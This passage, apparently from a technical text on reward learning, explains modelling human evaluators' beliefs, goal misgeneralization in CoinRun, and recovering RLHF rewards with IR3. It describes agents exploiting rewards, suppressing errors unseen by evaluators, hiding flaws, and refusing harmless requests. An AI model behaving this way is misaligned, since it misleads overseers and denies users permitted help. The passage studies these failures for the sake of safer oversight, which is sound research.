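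In practice the learner would not know the belief matrix, and different combinations of belief and reward can explain the same feedback. If the person rates the ambiguous NumPy log 0.5 better than stopping, they may believe there is a 10% chance of a success worth 5, or a 50% chance of a success worth 1. When the correct matrix leaves no ambiguity, a small error in the learner's matrix causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred return. For example, a learner that assumes 11% instead of 10% would infer a reward of about 4.5 instead of 5.

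### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads a log with thousands of lines assigns a probability to every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. They describe the person with two functions. The ontology $\lambda$ gives the true strength of each feature in a trajectory, which the person may be unable to work out. The feature belief $\epsilon$ gives the strengths that the person believes in after an observation. If feature $i$ has reward $r_i$, then

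$$G(\zeta) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\zeta)\,r_i, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,r_i.$$

$G$ is the true return and $G_O$ is the person's rating. To keep the theory simple, Lang and Forré assume that the person can state the ratings as numbers. The learner knows both functions and tries to find $r$.

The ambiguity disappears if the feature vector of every trajectory is a weighted sum of belief vectors. If $\lambda(\zeta) = \sum_o z_o\,\epsilon(o)$, then $G(\zeta) = \sum_o z_o\,G_O(o)$, so the learner can calculate every return from the ratings. If the learner has no prior knowledge of the rewards, this condition is also necessary. The belief matrix of Lang and colleagues is a special case in which the features are individual transitions.

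In a hypothetical example from Lang and Forré, four ratings are enough for a learner to predict a child's rating of any new story from its features. The child, Alice, cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four stories have these features in the strengths (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 0, 2), and Alice rates them −3, 1, 0 and 4. Solving the four resulting equations gives rewards of −2, 2, 1 and −1 for the four features.

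#### A flaw that nobody notices

In another example, a person rates four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because they don't believe that any of the four has such a flaw, the ratings contain no information about the reward for a security flaw, and a reward that encourages such flaws fits the ratings perfectly.

Adding a fifth block with a flaw that the person notices removes the ambiguity. Suppose the person rates a valid block 3 and an otherwise similar block with a visible flaw −7. The flaw must then lower the rating by 10. If the learner knows that a block rated 3 has the same kind of flaw but the person missed it, it can correct that rating to −7. The person can therefore miss some flaws as long as they notice others, but the learner has to recognise the missed flaws and know that the person missed them.

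#### Covering the person's beliefs

A learner is unlikely to know exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that it can use a different model if that model covers the person's. A model covers the person's if, for every set of feature rewards the person might have, some set of rewards in the model gives the same returns for all trajectories and the same ratings for all observations. A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the original. If it has none, any rewards in it that fit the ratings give the correct return.

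One example is a robot hand and a button in a grid of four cells. The person sees the grid only from below, so two states that are mirror images, top to bottom, look the same. The person cares about where the hand is in relation to the button when it presses, but not about the orientation of the grid. The learner's model has a separate reward for pressing in each of the 16 states. Without further assumptions, this model leaves ambiguity. For example, it allows an extra reward of 1 for pressing in one state and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. The person always considers the two equally likely, so the changes cancel in every rating. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that mirror images and rotations have equal rewards, and that only pressing can earn a reward. The learner can then find the correct return without using the person's own features.

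For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose to build a covering model from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data:

1. Feed whole trajectories to the network and treat its internal activations as the features $\lambda$.
2. Obtain the beliefs $\epsilon$ from a version of the network that misses what the person misses. This could be the same network given only what the person saw, the same network with an instruction to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version.
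3. Find the weighted sum of the activations in step 2 that best predicts the person's ratings.
4. Apply the same weights to the activations in step 1 to get the return.

The simplest version differs from ordinary RLHF only in that the reward model receives no more information than the person had while it learns from the ratings. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. Its main support is evidence that weighted sums of a network's activations often correspond to concepts people understand. Lang and Forré consider step 2 the most speculative. An instruction to think like an evaluator may change what the network writes without changing its activations. The network must also be able to detect what the person misses. If people give comparisons instead of ratings, the learned return is no longer guaranteed to be correct, because an unknown constant in the ratings can turn into different errors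 for different trajectories.

### Features that always occur together

Feedback can be ambiguous even when every feature is visible. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, giving a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

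In the notation of Lang and Forré, let the two features be getting the coin and reaching the end. Every successful training level has the feature vector (1, 1). Rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) fit the data equally well. A new level in which the agent reaches the end but misses the coin has the vector (0, 1). This vector is not a multiple of (1, 1), so the training data do not determine the level's return.

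The algebra is much the same as for the two kinds of CUDA success, where the comparisons determined only an average, but the remedy is different. In CoinRun the coin is visible on the screen, so it is enough to build levels in which the coin is somewhere else. In the CUDA case the log has to change, because it never shows whether the agent suppressed errors during a success. More installations would not help a person who reads the same log.

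A single such level would settle the question for a learner that solves equations. A neural network needs more, but perhaps not many more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere in a level. The effect was weaker in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in a random place within a region at the top right, and the agent continued to rely on its location until the region was quite large.

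*CoinRun* (2023) measured how often agents get the coin only because it lies in their path. After training on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, an agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 points may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. It also describes an agent that keeps learning on the new levels without rewards and turns back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stays stuck. A learner can detect from unlabelled levels that two features have separated, but it needs an assumption or further feedback to determine which one to pursue.

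#### What fills the gap

When the training data fit two goals equally well, some property of the learner determines which one it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Nothing in training made colour more important than shape, so the preference must come from the network or the way it learns. Whether going to the gem is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, which the training rewards did not specify.

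Their last experiment looks similar but has a different explanation. An agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue a useful step as if it were the goal. The training data were not ambiguous in the same way, because the agent often picked up a key and received no reward until it reached a chest.

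A small mistake of this kind in the reward itself can make an agent perform very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where reaching the real goal brings a large reward but is followed by a very long wait in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, so pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. If a learned reward also gives 5 for each step in a state that is only a means to the goal, staying there earns 5 per step, so the agent never leaves.

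Rewards learned from preferences can also depend on the wrong feature. In 2023 Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied control tasks in which some features were correlated with people's preferences but did not cause them. The learned rewards predicted new preferences well, but policies trained on them performed poorly. Optimisation had led the agent into states unlike those in the comparisons, and in those new states the features were no longer correlated. Testing the rewards on more comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

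### Recovering the reward of a language model

A language model trained with RLHF can pick up the same kind of shortcut. If people tend to prefer longer answers because they often contain more information, the model may learn to be wordy. Its developers may know the reward it was trained on, but outsiders see only its answers. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward by comparing the model's answers with those of the same model before RLHF.

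RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi_E(y \mid x)$ be the probability after training, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty. If the training fully succeeds, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

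This is the entropy-regularised formula for a task with one step, with the original model in place of random choice. The last term depends only on the prompt and could have any value. If training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 20% and leaves another at 10%, the first answer's reward is higher than the second's by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. But a reward that adds 100 to every answer to one prompt fits the model's behaviour equally well. The added 100 doesn't affect the choice between answers to the same prompt, but it could matter in a longer conversation, because an agent trained on such a reward would try to steer the user towards that prompt.

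Beigi and colleagues do not need to know the probabilities. They mix one answer from the trained model with several from the original model and train a network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels. They tested the method on models with three known faults: exploiting an artificial reward, writing at excessive length and refusing harmless requests. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on the recovered rewards won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the original RLHF models.

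The second result is weaker evidence that the reward is right, because any reward that explains the same behaviour should pass that test. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy. They say their method needs only a reward that faithfully explains how RLHF changed the model, not the exact reward used in training.

They then use the recovered reward to look for shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features, splits the reward into contributions from separate features. A feature is suspect if it raises the reward on known bad answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. Suspect features identified bad outputs with precision above 90%. A randomly chosen bad answer ranked above a randomly chosen normal one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with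 58 to 79% for a simple threshold on the reward. Retraining without the suspect features reduced the faults and kept the models' other abilities within 3% of their original level.

The search starts from answers that people have already recognised as bad, so it offers little help with flaws that evaluators never notice. It can also go wrong when features coincide. If every long answer in the sample is also more informative, the recovered reward may depend on length, information or both, and removing the suspect feature could remove something people value. Long but empty answers, or short but informative ones, would separate the two. The recovered reward also reflects what training encouraged, including any mistakes in people's comparisons. If people approved answers because they never saw the errors hidden in them, even a perfect reconstruction would reward hiding errors.
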